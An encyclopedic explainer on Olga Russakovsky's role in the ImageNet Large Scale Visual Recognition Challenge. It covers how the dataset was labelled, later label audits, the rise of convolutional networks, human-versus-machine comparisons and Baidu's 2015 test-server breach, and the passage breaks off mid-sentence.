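# Olga Russakovsky and the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC)

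## What was the ImageNet challenge, and what was Olga Russakovsky's part in it?

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly contest, held from 2010 to 2017, for computer programs that name and locate objects in photographs. The organisers took its categories and most of its photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 14.2 million labelled photographs in 21,841 categories, which a team under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li first published in 2009. Olga Russakovsky, then a doctoral student of Li's at Stanford University, first appears among the organisers in 2013 and stayed until the last round. She is also the first of twelve authors on the paper that documents the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (International Journal of Computer Vision, 2015). The paper had 48,232 citations by December 2024, according to Russakovsky's curriculum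 vitae (2024).

### Object recognition and benchmarks

Object recognition is the branch of computer vision that identifies the things in a picture. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, a few for the colour of each pixel, and two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every number. Handwritten rules for connecting these numbers to the word "dog" have never worked well, so researchers give a program many labelled training images, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal settings until its outputs mostly match the labels.

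Researchers measure a program's agreement with the labels on test images that weren't used in training, because a program could simply store the training images. A benchmark is a fixed set of test images and a fixed scoring rule, so that different groups can compare their programs. The ILSVRC organisers gave out the test photographs without the labels, and teams sent in their programs' outputs for the organisers to score. If the teams had seen the labels, they could have tuned their programs to those photographs, even without meaning to. To check their progress, teams had a separate set of labelled validation images.

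### From PASCAL VOC to ILSVRC

The contest was modeled on PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes), which had run in Europe since 2005. The 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC had 19,737 images in 20 classes of everyday things such as cars, cats and chairs. ImageNet was a much larger project. Li began work on the idea in 2006, when most research in the field focused on algorithms rather than data. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. Each ImageNet category is a synset, a WordNet entry that groups words sharing one meaning. The team searched the web for candidate photographs and paid online workers to check them.

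Li approached the PASCAL VOC organisers about working together, and the first ILSVRC ran as a "taster competition" alongside PASCAL VOC 2010 (ImageNet, 2010). In *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, an email to ImageNet's users on 12 April 2010, Li (2010) wrote that the contest was meant to complement PASCAL VOC, with image search and automatic annotation in mind. To attract as many groups as possible, the organisers released a simple baseline program and ready-made numerical descriptions of every image.

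The first ILSVRC had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 classes, about 74 times as many images as PASCAL VOC and 50 times as many classes. Roughly 1.2 million of them were training images from ImageNet. The organisers collected the other 200,000 afresh, 50,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing, and removed duplicates of the training images. In their overview slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, Berg, Li and Deng (2010) suggested that the "idiosyncrasies of WordNet may be less critical" because naming categories was only a step towards other uses. Some of those idiosyncrasies, which concerned words for people, later caused serious trouble.

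### The three tasks

Classification was the only task in 2010. For each test image a program gave up to five categories, in descending order of confidence, and the organisers compared them with the one label they had on record. If $l_1, \dots, l_5$ are the five guesses and $g$ is the recorded label, the error on that image is

$$e = \min_j d(l_j, g),$$

where $d$ is 0 if the two categories match and 1 if they differ. One match among the five is enough, then, and the average of $e$ over all test images is the top-5 error. The allowance of five has a practical reason. A photograph usually shows several things and the record holds one of them, so a program that correctly found the table would otherwise lose to one that found the cup standing on it.

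In the first two years the organisers computed a second score that took WordNet's hierarchy into account. The penalty for a wrong guess was larger the further up the hierarchy one had to go to find a category that covered both the guess and the label, so mistaking one breed of dog for another was penalised less than mistaking a dog for a lorry. Berg and colleagues reported that the 2010 entries ranked in almost the same order on both scores, and the organisers dropped the hierarchical one in 2012.

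In that first year, the winning team, from the company NEC, the University of Illinois and Rutgers University, had a top-5 error of 28%, compared with 80% for the baseline program. Averaged over all entries, the error was 12% for odometers and 14% for websites, but 92% for two kinds of tree, logwood and the China tree.

The challenge added single-object localization in 2011 as a trial run, which ImageNet (2011) listed as a "taster" on that year's contest page. Each of the five guesses came with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the visible parts of an object. A guess counted only if its category was right and its box overlapped the recorded box by more than 50%. If the image contained several objects of the labelled category, the box could match any of them. In 2012 localization became a full task, and a third task involved distinguishing 120 breeds of dog.

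Detection, added in 2013, is much harder. A program had to find every object from 200 categories in each image and return a category, a box and a confidence score for each. It lost marks for missing an object or reporting the same one twice, and some test images contained none of the 200 categories. The team with the best accuracy on the largest number of categories won. The organisers modelled the task on PASCAL VOC but used many more images. According to the contest page of ImageNet (2013), there were 395,909 training images and 40,152 test images, compared with 5,717 and 10,991 in the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. "Person" was one of the categories, and people appear in more than a quarter of the validation images. For 2014 the organisers added another 60,658 training images from Flickr, with 132,953 new boxes, according to ImageNet (2014).

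### How a year went

The schedule changed little from year to year. According to ImageNet (2010), the organisers released the training and validation images and scoring software on 3 May 2010, and the test images on 16 June. Submissions closed on 30 August after an extension. The organisers published the full results on 3 September, and the winners explained their methods on 11 September at a workshop in Crete during the European Conference on Computer Vision. More than 150 people or groups registered that year, but only 11 teams submitted entries.

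After the 2012 contest, the organisers used the hidden test labels to run an evaluation server, where researchers could compare new methods with the competition entries (ImageNet 2012). They later published the test labels for 2010. The rules also grew more detailed as companies joined. From 2014 a team could keep its method secret by making a "closed" entry, though it then got less time at the workshop, and the organisers ranked programs trained on outside images separately. Each team could enter up to five algorithms, and versions that differed only in their settings did not count as separate algorithms.

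Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, counted 35 entries in 2010, 15 in 2011 and 29 in 2012. After a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, the number rose to 81 in 2013, 123 in 2014, 157 in 2015 and a peak of 172 in 2016, then fell to 115 in 2017, the final year.

### Russakovsky's part

Russakovsky took a degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Stanford in 2007. She then spent three years there as a research assistant to Andrew Ng, working on projects that included object detection and a robot that could operate unfamiliar elevators. In 2010 she moved to Li's laboratory at the same university. On 10 September 2010, the day before the ILSVRC workshop, she gave a talk at the same conference on learning visual attributes from large datasets, but there is no sign that she was running the contest. Li copied her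 email to Jia Deng and Alexander Berg, who also presented the 2010 results with Li. The organisers on the 2011 page are Berg, Deng, Sanjeev Satheesh, Hao Su and Li, and Aditya Khosla joined them in 2012.

Her name first appears in 2013, at the head of the list. The order of names is weak evidence of who did what, but the workshop programme for that year, from ImageNet (2013), is better evidence. Berg had given the overview of the contest in 2011 and Li in 2012. In 2013 Russakovsky introduced and analysed the new detection contest on her own, and classification and localization with Berg. She co-organised the workshop every year from 2013 to 2017, including after she moved to Carnegie Mellon University as a postdoctoral fellow in September 2015. ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017) lists her first among the organisers of the final workshop. The slides for that last contest list Eunbyung Park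 and Wei Liu of the University of North Carolina ahead of her, so by then others may have been doing more of the daily work.

Much of her doctoral research was about the contest or grew out of its needs. The first question was whether its photographs were too easy, since many ImageNet pictures show a single object in the middle of the frame. *Detecting avocados to zucchinis* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2013) compared the 2012 data with PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark. The 562 ILSVRC categories in which objects were hardest to locate matched PASCAL VOC in object size and in how often a box placed by chance would be right. So a little over half of ILSVRC was as demanding as PASCAL VOC on these measures, and that half had 28 times as many categories.

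Labelling images for detection was expensive, because someone had to establish which of 200 categories each image contained. Russakovsky was the second author, after Deng, of the 2014 paper "Scalable multi-label annotation", which presented a cheaper way to get such labels through crowdsourcing (paying many online workers to do small tasks). A year later she was first author of a paper on dividing the labelling of objects between people and programs. She completed her thesis, "Scaling Up Object Detection", under Li in September 2015. She was also one of the contest's most active speakers in those years, if not the most active. Her curriculum vitae lists seven talks about ILSVRC between September 2014 and March 2015, including talks at Apple, Yahoo and Baidu.

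In 2016 she shared the PAMI Everingham Prize, an award in computer vision, with Berg, Deng, Li and Liu for "a series of datasets and challenges since 2010". AI4ALL, the education charity she co-founded, says in its biography *Dr. Olga Russakovsky* that she received the prize as one of the leaders of ILSVRC. She joined Princeton University as an assistant professor in 2017. As of December 2024 she was an associate professor of computer science there and associate director of the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence. Her research group worked largely on fairness in computer vision and had re-examined ImageNet's pictures of people.

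### Who deserves credit for what

The 2009 paper that presented ImageNet has six authors: Jia Deng, Wei Dong, Richard Socher, Li-Jia Li, Kai Li and Fei-Fei Li. Russakovsky, who was working for Ng that year, is not one of them. Profiles often credit her with an earlier role than she had. Computer Vision News, in *ImageNet* (2021), for example, introduced her as "one of the original creators of ImageNet". That description would better fit the contest's detection data, which she helped make.

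The other confusion comes from citing the 2015 paper as "Russakovsky et al.", which makes it look like one person's project with helpers. The author list marks Russakovsky and Deng as equal contributors, and Deng had been with the work longer than anyone except Li. He was first author of the 2009 ImageNet paper, presented the first contest with Li and Berg, and was an organiser from then on. Berg, who was at Stony Brook University and later at North Carolina, had proposed in 2009 that the programs should locate objects as well as name them. Satheesh, Su and Khosla, who ran the contest before Russakovsky's name appears among the organisers, are also authors. The organisers ask anyone who uses the data to cite both the 2009 and the 2015 paper, because the contest and its dataset depend on both.

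## How was the dataset built, and how accurate are its labels?

The ILSVRC organisers had to label more than a million photographs on a limited budget, so they split the work into small questions that untrained people could answer online. Russakovsky and colleagues described the method in the 2015 paper and estimated that 99.7% of the classification labels were correct. Later audits found many more errors, about 12% in the most recent one. The groups counted errors differently, which explains some but not all of the disagreement.

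### Choosing categories and finding photographs

In 2010 the organisers drew 1,000 synsets at random from those in ImageNet at the time and removed obscure ones by hand. No synset could lie above another in WordNet's hierarchy, so the list couldn't contain both "dog" and a breed of dog. In 2011 they changed 321 synsets, partly to remove categories such as "New Zealand beach" that nobody could sensibly draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with breeds of dog, to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart, and the list stayed the same after that. The rule about the hierarchy didn't stop categories from overlapping in the photographs, and the final list has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

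To find photographs, the ImageNet team entered each synset's synonyms into several search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the team expanded the set of queries. If a word from the parent category also appeared in a synset's definition, they added that word to the query. For example, WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The organisers collected the validation and test images in the same way and divided them at random, so labels in the two sets should be about equally reliable.

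The search term also determined the label. A photograph found by searching for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet, and workers either accepted or rejected it.

### How the workers voted

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a set of candidate photographs with a definition of the synset and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the photographs that contained the object. They were instructed to select a photograph even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered.

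Several workers judged each image, but the number of votes needed varied by category. Most people can recognise a cat, but it might take five workers to settle whether a cat is Burmese. For each category, the organisers therefore had at least 10 workers vote on a random sample of images. They used these votes to make a table of the probability that an image belonged to the category, given its votes. They then collected votes on each remaining image until this probability passed a fixed threshold.

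This saves money on easy categories and collects more votes on hard ones, but it can't correct a mistake that most workers share. If most of them confuse two similar terriers, more votes only add confidence in the wrong label.

### Drawing the boxes

Voting works better for yes-or-no questions than for drawings, because getting a reliable bounding box by consensus would require several workers to draw the same object, which is slow. *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* (Su, Deng and Li, 2012, with Li credited as "Li Fei-Fei") proposed paying for one drawing and then checking it. One worker draws a box around one object, a second checks that the box is tight, and a third checks whether any object of that category still lacks a box. If one does, the cycle repeats. Both checks are quick multiple-choice questions, so they cost less than repeated drawing. To catch careless checkers,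 the system mixed in images whose answers the organisers already knew.

The organisers tested the system on 200 images from each of 10 ImageNet categories, including balloons, bears and bookshelves. In 97.9% of the images, every object of the category had a box, and 99.2% of the boxes were tight. The 2015 paper also gives the 97.9% figure for ILSVRC, although the test covered only these 10 categories. For 2012, the workers boxed all 150,000 validation and test images and about 524,000 training images. The organisers left 3.5% of images out of the localization scoring because it wasn't clear how to box each object separately, as with a bunch of bananas.

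Very small objects needed a different scoring rule. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, people's boxes are off by about 5 pixels on average. If an object measures 10 by 10 pixels and the box around it 20 by 20, the overlap is only 100/400, or 25%, and the usual 50% rule would reject the box. For an object $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, the detection task therefore required an overlap of only

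$$\min\left(0.5,\ \frac{wh}{(w+10)(h+10)}\right).$$

This lowers the requirement for objects smaller than about 25 by 25 pixels, which make up 5.5% of those in the detection validation set.

### Twelve million questions

The detection task had 200 classes and about 60,000 validation and test images, so asking about every class in every image would have taken 12 million questions, not counting the work of drawing boxes. That is 80 times the 150,000 needed to give each validation and test image in the classification task one label.

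*Scalable Multi-label Annotation* (Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to skip most of these questions. An image rarely contains more than a dozen kinds of object, so nearly all the answers are "no". One general question can settle many of them at once. Workers first answer "is there an animal in the image?". If there isn't, the system records "no" for cat, dog and every other animal. If there is, it asks narrower questions, such as whether there is a mammal or an animal with no legs, until it reaches individual classes. In a trial with 200 objects and 20,000 images, the method cut the workers' time by up to a factor of six.

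The general version of the algorithm uses statistics from labelled images to choose each question. The organisers had no such images for the detection task, so they wrote the hierarchy by hand, which took several attempts.

A wrong "no" does more harm to the labels than a wrong "yes". If a worker wrongly answers "no" to "animal", the system rules out every animal without further checks, and a program that correctly finds a dog in the image loses marks. A wrong "yes" only leads to a few more questions, and the later answers will correct the mistake. The organisers therefore preferred broad, clear questions such as "is there a mammal in the image?" to narrow ones such as "is there an animal that can climb trees?", which a worker might answer either way for the same picture.

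A year later, *Best of Both Worlds* (Olga Russakovsky, Li-Jia Li and Fei-Fei Li, 2015) added computer vision to the process. The user sets the desired precision or the amount of human work to pay for, and the system combines workers' answers with the output of vision programs. The paper tests the system on the 2014 detection images.

### One label, five guesses

Each classification image kept its single label, so the top-5 rule allows five guesses. If an image labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, a program can guess "apple" first and "strawberry" second and still have an error of 0.

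The rule also counts some real mistakes as correct. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) looked at cases where a program's first guess missed the label but a later guess matched it. For the newer programs they tested, the first guess and the label named two different objects in the picture in only about 20% of these cases. The extra guesses were meant to avoid penalizing programs for naming another object in the picture, but most of their benefit came from other cases.

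### The 99.7% claim

The 99.7% accuracy figure is based on two checks. An independent group verified images from 80 synsets of mammals and vehicles in the full ImageNet, and the organisers examined 1,500 ILSVRC test images and found 5 wrong labels. With so few errors, the true error rate could be between about 0.1% and 0.8%. The count of 5 also appears in the 2015 paper's analysis of mistakes that a person and a program made on 1,500 test images, so the organisers may have looked most closely at images that either got wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues acknowledged that errors remained, mainly in categories such as bird species, and described them as a drawback of using non-experts.

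### What the audits did

Four later audits used validation images, because the test labels remained secret.

Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 images, 10 from each class. For each image, they combined the original label with the predictions of 10 programs, which gave about 14 possible labels. Up to nine workers then judged each label separately, much as the original workers had. Where more than one label seemed possible, other workers saw the most likely labels side by side, chose one for each object and identified the main object.

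*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) rechecked the labels of all 50,000 images. The researchers kept the original label when six programs all agreed with it. Five people reviewed each of the other 24,889 images, seeing up to eight possible labels at a time. A statistical model weighted their answers by how reliable each person seemed. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote because it often came from expert websites. This process left 3,163 images with no label.

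Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 5,440 images with suspicious labels, where a neural network gave another class a much higher probability than the recorded one. Five workers then said whether each image showed the original label, the network's suggestion, both or neither.

The newest full audit is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). They trained seven annotators instead of hiring a crowd, and each annotator worked through groups of related classes. The annotators first studied the photographs in each class and rewrote its definition where necessary. Then, with suggestions from vision programs, they drew a box around every object they noticed on first viewing that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes.

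| Source | Images | What counts as a wrong label | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues | 1,500 test images | The organisers judged it incorrect | 0.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | No worker saw the labelled object | 1.5% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 50,000, of which workers checked 5,440 | Fewer than three of five workers chose the original label | 5.8% |
| Beyer and colleagues | The 46,837 that still had a label | The original label is not among the new ones | 10% |
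| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | The labelled object is not among those boxed | 12% |

### Why the figures differ

The original workers answered whether the labelled object was in the picture, but not whether it was the only object or the best one to name, and the labels are much less accurate on those points. Tsipras and colleagues found objects from two or more classes in 2,156 of their 10,000 images. In 650 of these, most workers chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. The measured share of images with several valid labels depends heavily on how carefully people look, and is 33.3% according to Volkov and colleagues but 14.9% in the labels of Beyer and colleagues.

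An image with several valid labels isn't mislabelled by the 2015 standard, however, and such images explain only part of the gap. In the newest audit, 16,666 images have more than one valid label, but the 15,279 whose original label is among them don't count towards the 12%. Such images account for more of the errors reported by Northcutt and colleagues, whose 2,916 errors include 597 images in which most workers saw both objects. Workers reached no majority on another 598. For the remaining 1,721 images, or 3.4%, most workers preferred the other label or rejected both. Even this is probably an underestimate, because nobody checked the images that the program didn't flag.

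A bigger problem is that the original workers saw one label at a time. "Quill" seems right for a picture of a feather boa if "feather boa" isn't offered as an alternative. Beyer and colleagues found a similar error, a school bus labelled "passenger car". When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original procedure, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the recorded one for nearly 40% of images. Non-experts shown a terrier with the name of the wrong breed will often accept it. If the people who checked the labels for the 2015 paper also saw them one at a time, they would have missed many of the same errors.

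The 12% figure does measure wrong labels, but by a stricter standard. It covers about 1,900 images that contain none of the 1,000 classes and about 4,150 that contain some class but not the recorded one. Some of these labels count as wrong because of the new definitions. The class "ear", for example, means a spike of grain in WordNet, but most of its photographs show corn on the cob and other forms of corn. A label could also count as wrong because its object was too small to notice at first glance. The annotators weren't wildlife experts, and they could see programs' suggestions as they worked. A reasonable estimate is that between 3% and 12% of the labels are wrong, at least ten times the rate in the 2015 paper.

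Programs can also learn patterns in how the dataset was labelled. Images labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all separate classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a program choosing at random among the valid labels would match the recorded one about 30% of the time. Two of the best programs matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which object the label was likely to name.

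Label errors are more common among images that programs get wrong. *ImageNet-Hard*, a test set of difficult images, draws partly on the ILSVRC validation set. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are wrong, or 44% after correcting for errors that the judges missed.

### Two lessons about labelling

Russakovsky and colleagues drew two lessons from the work, and the audits support both. One was that "all human intelligence tasks need to be exceptionally well-designed". The first version of every labelling interface had been bad, usually unusable, and workers had found any ambiguity in the questions. Design also made a large difference for Tsipras and colleagues, whose workers accepted far fewer labels when they saw the possible ones side by side. Russakovsky later co-wrote *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016), a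 survey of how researchers keep labels accurate while limiting the work involved.

The other lesson was that a larger dataset always brings unexpected problems. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write their guidelines in advance, because earlier studies had already listed many of the dataset's faults. Instead, they revised the guidelines and class definitions repeatedly, and were still making a second pass through the images when they published.

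Their audit covers only the validation set, and the training set is about 25 times larger. Beyer and colleagues checked the training labels with a program instead of people, and its predictions did not match about 10% of them. When they removed those images and trained a standard network on the rest, its accuracy on the original validation labels rose by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, with the largest gain in the longest training run.

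## What did the contest show about deep learning, and about machines compared with people?

In 2012, a convolutional neural network, which learns visual features directly from pixels, won ILSVRC by almost 10 percentage points. Within two years, nearly every team was using one. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017. One trained person beat the best program of 2014, with an error of 5.1% against 6.8%. Programs passed that person's score in early 2015, but later experiments with more people and new photographs showed that the scores had overstated how good the programs were.

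### The results year by year

| Year | Classification, top-5 error | Localization error | Detection, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 42.5% | – |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 34.2% | – |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29.9% | 22.6% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 25.3% | 43.9% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 9% | 62% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 66% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 6.2% | 73% |

The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from Park and colleagues. Higher is better only in the last column. Mean average precision is the share of a program's boxes that are correct, averaged over different proportions of objects found and then over the 200 categories. The 2014 detection winner also trained on outside data. The best result that year without it was 37.2%.

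The categories changed in 2011 and 2012, so the first three classification results are only roughly comparable. The test photographs stayed the same from 2012, when the error was 16.4%, through its fall to 2.3%. In 2015 the organisers dropped classification as a separate task and required a box with every guess, but teams interested only in naming objects could return the whole image as the box (ImageNet, 2015).

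### Hand-designed features

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 worked in stages, most of them designed by people. They first described many small patches of a photograph with fixed formulas. One formula, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within a patch, and another, LBP, records which pixels are brighter than their neighbours. The programs then combined the patch descriptions into one long list of numbers for the whole image. Finally, a simple classifier learned from the labelled images how much weight to give each number for each category.

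The 2010 winner, NEC, used SIFT and LBP. The 2011 winner, a team from Xerox's European research centre, used Fisher vectors, which record how the patches in one image differ from the usual mix of patches. Fisher vectors did well in every contest up to 2014, but progress with these kinds of methods had slowed by 2012. The best program using them had an error of 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, although the 90 new dog breeds may have made the 2012 contest harder.

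### What SuperVision did differently

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built the 2012 winner, SuperVision, now better known as AlexNet. The network took the red, green and blue values of the pixels and gave a probability for each label, with no hand-designed descriptors in between.

A neural network has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explained to the contest workshop that the units in a layer of a convolutional network apply the same small filter to different parts of the input. A filter that responds to an edge in one corner of a photograph therefore responds to the same edge elsewhere, and the network needs far fewer weights.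 Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones into more complex patterns. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the labels determine the features as well as the final decision.

SuperVision had 60 million weights, about 50 for every training image, and a network of that size can memorise its training set. To prevent this, the team used dropout, which switches off random units at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. They also wrote an efficient program to train the network on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once.

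On the data that every team had, SuperVision's error was 16.4%, 9.8 points lower than the 26.2% of the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The lead is often given as nearly 11 points, but that figure uses a SuperVision entry with an error of 15.3%, which had trained on extra images from the full ImageNet. The next three teams were all within 3.5 points of the runner-up. SuperVision's lead in localization was larger, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0%, even though its method for placing boxes was the weaker one according to Russakovsky and colleagues.

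Most entries in 2013 were convolutional networks. The classification winner that year, Clarifai, averaged the outputs of several. Google's GoogLeNet won in 2014, and the runner-up, from Oxford, used up to 19 layers. Microsoft's winning entry in 2015 used up to 152 layers. Detection took a year longer than classification to shift to convolutional networks. The 2013 detection winner, from the University of Amsterdam, still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores.

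### Data, processors or algorithm?

Every team in 2012 could use the same 1.2 million training images, so the data can't explain why SuperVision beat the others. Extra images lowered its error by only 1.1 points. Graphics processors weren't enough by themselves. The Amsterdam team had used one in 2011 to train a classifier on hand-designed features, and its error was 31.0%. From 2012 to 2017 the training images for classification stayed the same while the error fell by a factor of seven, so better methods and more computing power must account for nearly all of the improvement. Teams changed both at once, so the contest results don't show how much each contributed.

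For detection, Russakovsky and colleagues tried to separate data from method. Mean average precision rose by 21.3 points between 2013 and 2014, but the organisers had enlarged the training set in the meantime, and the 2014 winner had also trained on the classification images. The paper therefore compares programs that differ in only one respect:

- The Amsterdam team's 2013 program rose from 22.6% to 26.3% when it trained on the larger 2014 set. A program from Berkeley rose from 31.4% to 34.5%.
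- Adding the classification images raised NEC's 2013 program from 19.6% to 20.9%, and Amsterdam's 2014 program from 32.0% to 35.4%.
- On the same 2014 data, Amsterdam's new method scored 32.0% and its old one 26.3%.

Each addition of data contributed about 1 to 4 points, so the two together account for at most about 8 points of the 21.3-point gain. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from better algorithms, and that more data would probably help further.

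There is a good case for giving the data more credit. These comparisons measure the value of adding images to an already large collection, but don't show how the new methods would have done with a small one. The 2014 enlargement, for example, added only about 15% to the number of detection training images. PASCAL VOC 2010 had fewer than 20,000 images, and a network of SuperVision's size would have had over 3,000 weights for each of them. Dropout might not have prevented memorisation with so few images, and the hand-designed features might well have won. The value of extra data also seems to depend on the method, since the classification images helped the 2014 program more than twice as much as the 2013 one.

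The 2015 paper says that the large training set, together with efficient software and graphics processors, made it possible to learn directly from pixels. The network probably needed all three. The 2012 result required the dataset, and the method explains why one team benefited from the data so much more than the others.

### What programs still found hard

To see which objects remained difficult, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved on each category. Accuracy averaged 94.6%. It reached 100% on 121 of the 1,000 categories, and the lowest accuracy was 59%. Hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants were among the hardest. Programs did better on natural things (97.0%) than on man-made ones (92.8%). They also did worse on objects without surface texture.

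Programs named very large things, such as mosques and steel arch bridges, with 96.4% accuracy, but drew the box locating them correctly only 73.4% of the time. Russakovsky and her coauthors inferred that the surroundings often revealed the category.

### One person against GoogLeNet

The 2015 paper also compared GoogLeNet with people on the classification task. The researchers built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and the person picked five categories. The list followed WordNet's hierarchy, so similar categories were close together. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know a suitable category existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised.

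The first annotator, Andrej Karpathy, was one of the paper's authors. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with a top-5 error of 5.1% against GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same images. On his website, he says people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet". The second annotator practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, with an error of 12.0% against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category. Labelling took about a minute per image on average, but several minutes for some animals.

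Karpathy's lead was statistically significant (p = 0.022, one-sided), so it probably wasn't due to the choice of photographs. The test doesn't measure how other people would do, and the second annotator's result suggests that practice matters a great deal. Both people got only 5 of the 204 images they both labelled wrong. The paper's estimate of the error for an "optimistic" human is therefore 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on those images. The estimate is generous because it counts an image as correct if either person got it right, which allows up to ten guesses instead of five.

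The researchers then sorted the mistakes on the 1,500 images by cause. GoogLeNet had made 102 and Karpathy 76.

| Cause of the mistake | GoogLeNet | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Very small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 6 | 0 |
| Very similar categories, such as breeds of dog | 7 | 28 |
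| Unaware that the category existed | – | 18 |
| Too few example pictures | – | 4 |

Another 5 or so on each side came from wrong labels. Karpathy could identify a barely visible object from its context, such as a quill from a few feathers near someone's hand. GoogLeNet was better at telling apart animals that most people never learn to distinguish.

Russakovsky and colleagues predicted that people would soon beat the best programs only with "significant effort, expertise, and time". Within months, programs beat the human error rate of 5.1%. The Register (2015) reported error rates of 4.94% for Microsoft, 4.8% for Google and 4.58% for the Chinese company Baidu. Some people then claimed that programs had "superhuman" vision, although the comparison was with one person on 1,500 photographs. Russakovsky pointed out in 2015 that people recognise far more than 1,000 categories and can judge the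 context of an image.

### A retest with five people

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison with more people and a fairer score. With five guesses, a program that can't tell turtles apart can still be marked correct by naming all five kinds in the list. Shankar and colleagues allowed one guess and counted it as correct if it matched any valid label.

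Three of the researchers spent three months finding the valid labels by checking 182,597 predictions that 72 programs had made on about 40,000 images. Five of the researchers then trained for the test by practising on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, writing a 400-page guide and consulting a dog-show judge. During the test they could look at 100 example pictures per category. Three of the five had already seen the test images, so they stayed away from the data for six months beforehand.

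On 1,000 ILSVRC validation images, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best program of 2020, which had also trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5%. Three of the five people scored higher than that, including both newcomers. All five scored 3 to 9 points higher than the programs of early 2015, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy were premature by this measure.

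People and programs still had the same strengths as before. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored 99.1% and the best program 95.0%. In the whole test, which also included 1,000 newer photographs, all five people got ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 programs got wrong, 19 showed objects. However, these five people had trained much harder than almost anyone would, and programs have improved since 2020.

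### The Baidu breach

Baidu's record of 4.58% did not last long. Between contests, researchers could send results to the organisers' test server twice a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a Baidu team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 in one five-day period.

The limit exists because every score gives a team a little information about the hidden labels. A team that tests many near-identical programs can report whichever happened to score best, or use the scores to decide what to develop next. By a rough calculation, with 100,000 test images and an error near 4.6%, chance alone could make the best of 200 equally good programs look about 0.2 points better than it is. Baidu's lead over Google was about the same size, though the effect of chance would be smaller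 for programs that make mostly the same mistakes.

The organisers noticed the pattern on 14 May and announced the breach on 19 May without naming the team. On 22 May they told the team that its results were not comparable with other teams', and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. Ren Wu, writing for the team, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu held its own inquiry and dismissed him. AIwire (2015) quoted Wu's reply that "the allegation of cheating is completely baseless".

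### A new test set

By 2019 researchers had spent years choosing methods by their scores on the same public validation images. This broke no rules, but the methods might have come to suit those images in particular. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by collecting 10,000 new photographs, known as ImageNetV2. They followed the original procedure closely, using Flickr pictures from about the same years and giving Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions.

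Every program did worse on it. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a program's first guess matches the label, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most programs. The best program's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

Yet the ranking of the programs hardly changed. The two accuracies, in per cent, followed a nearly straight line:

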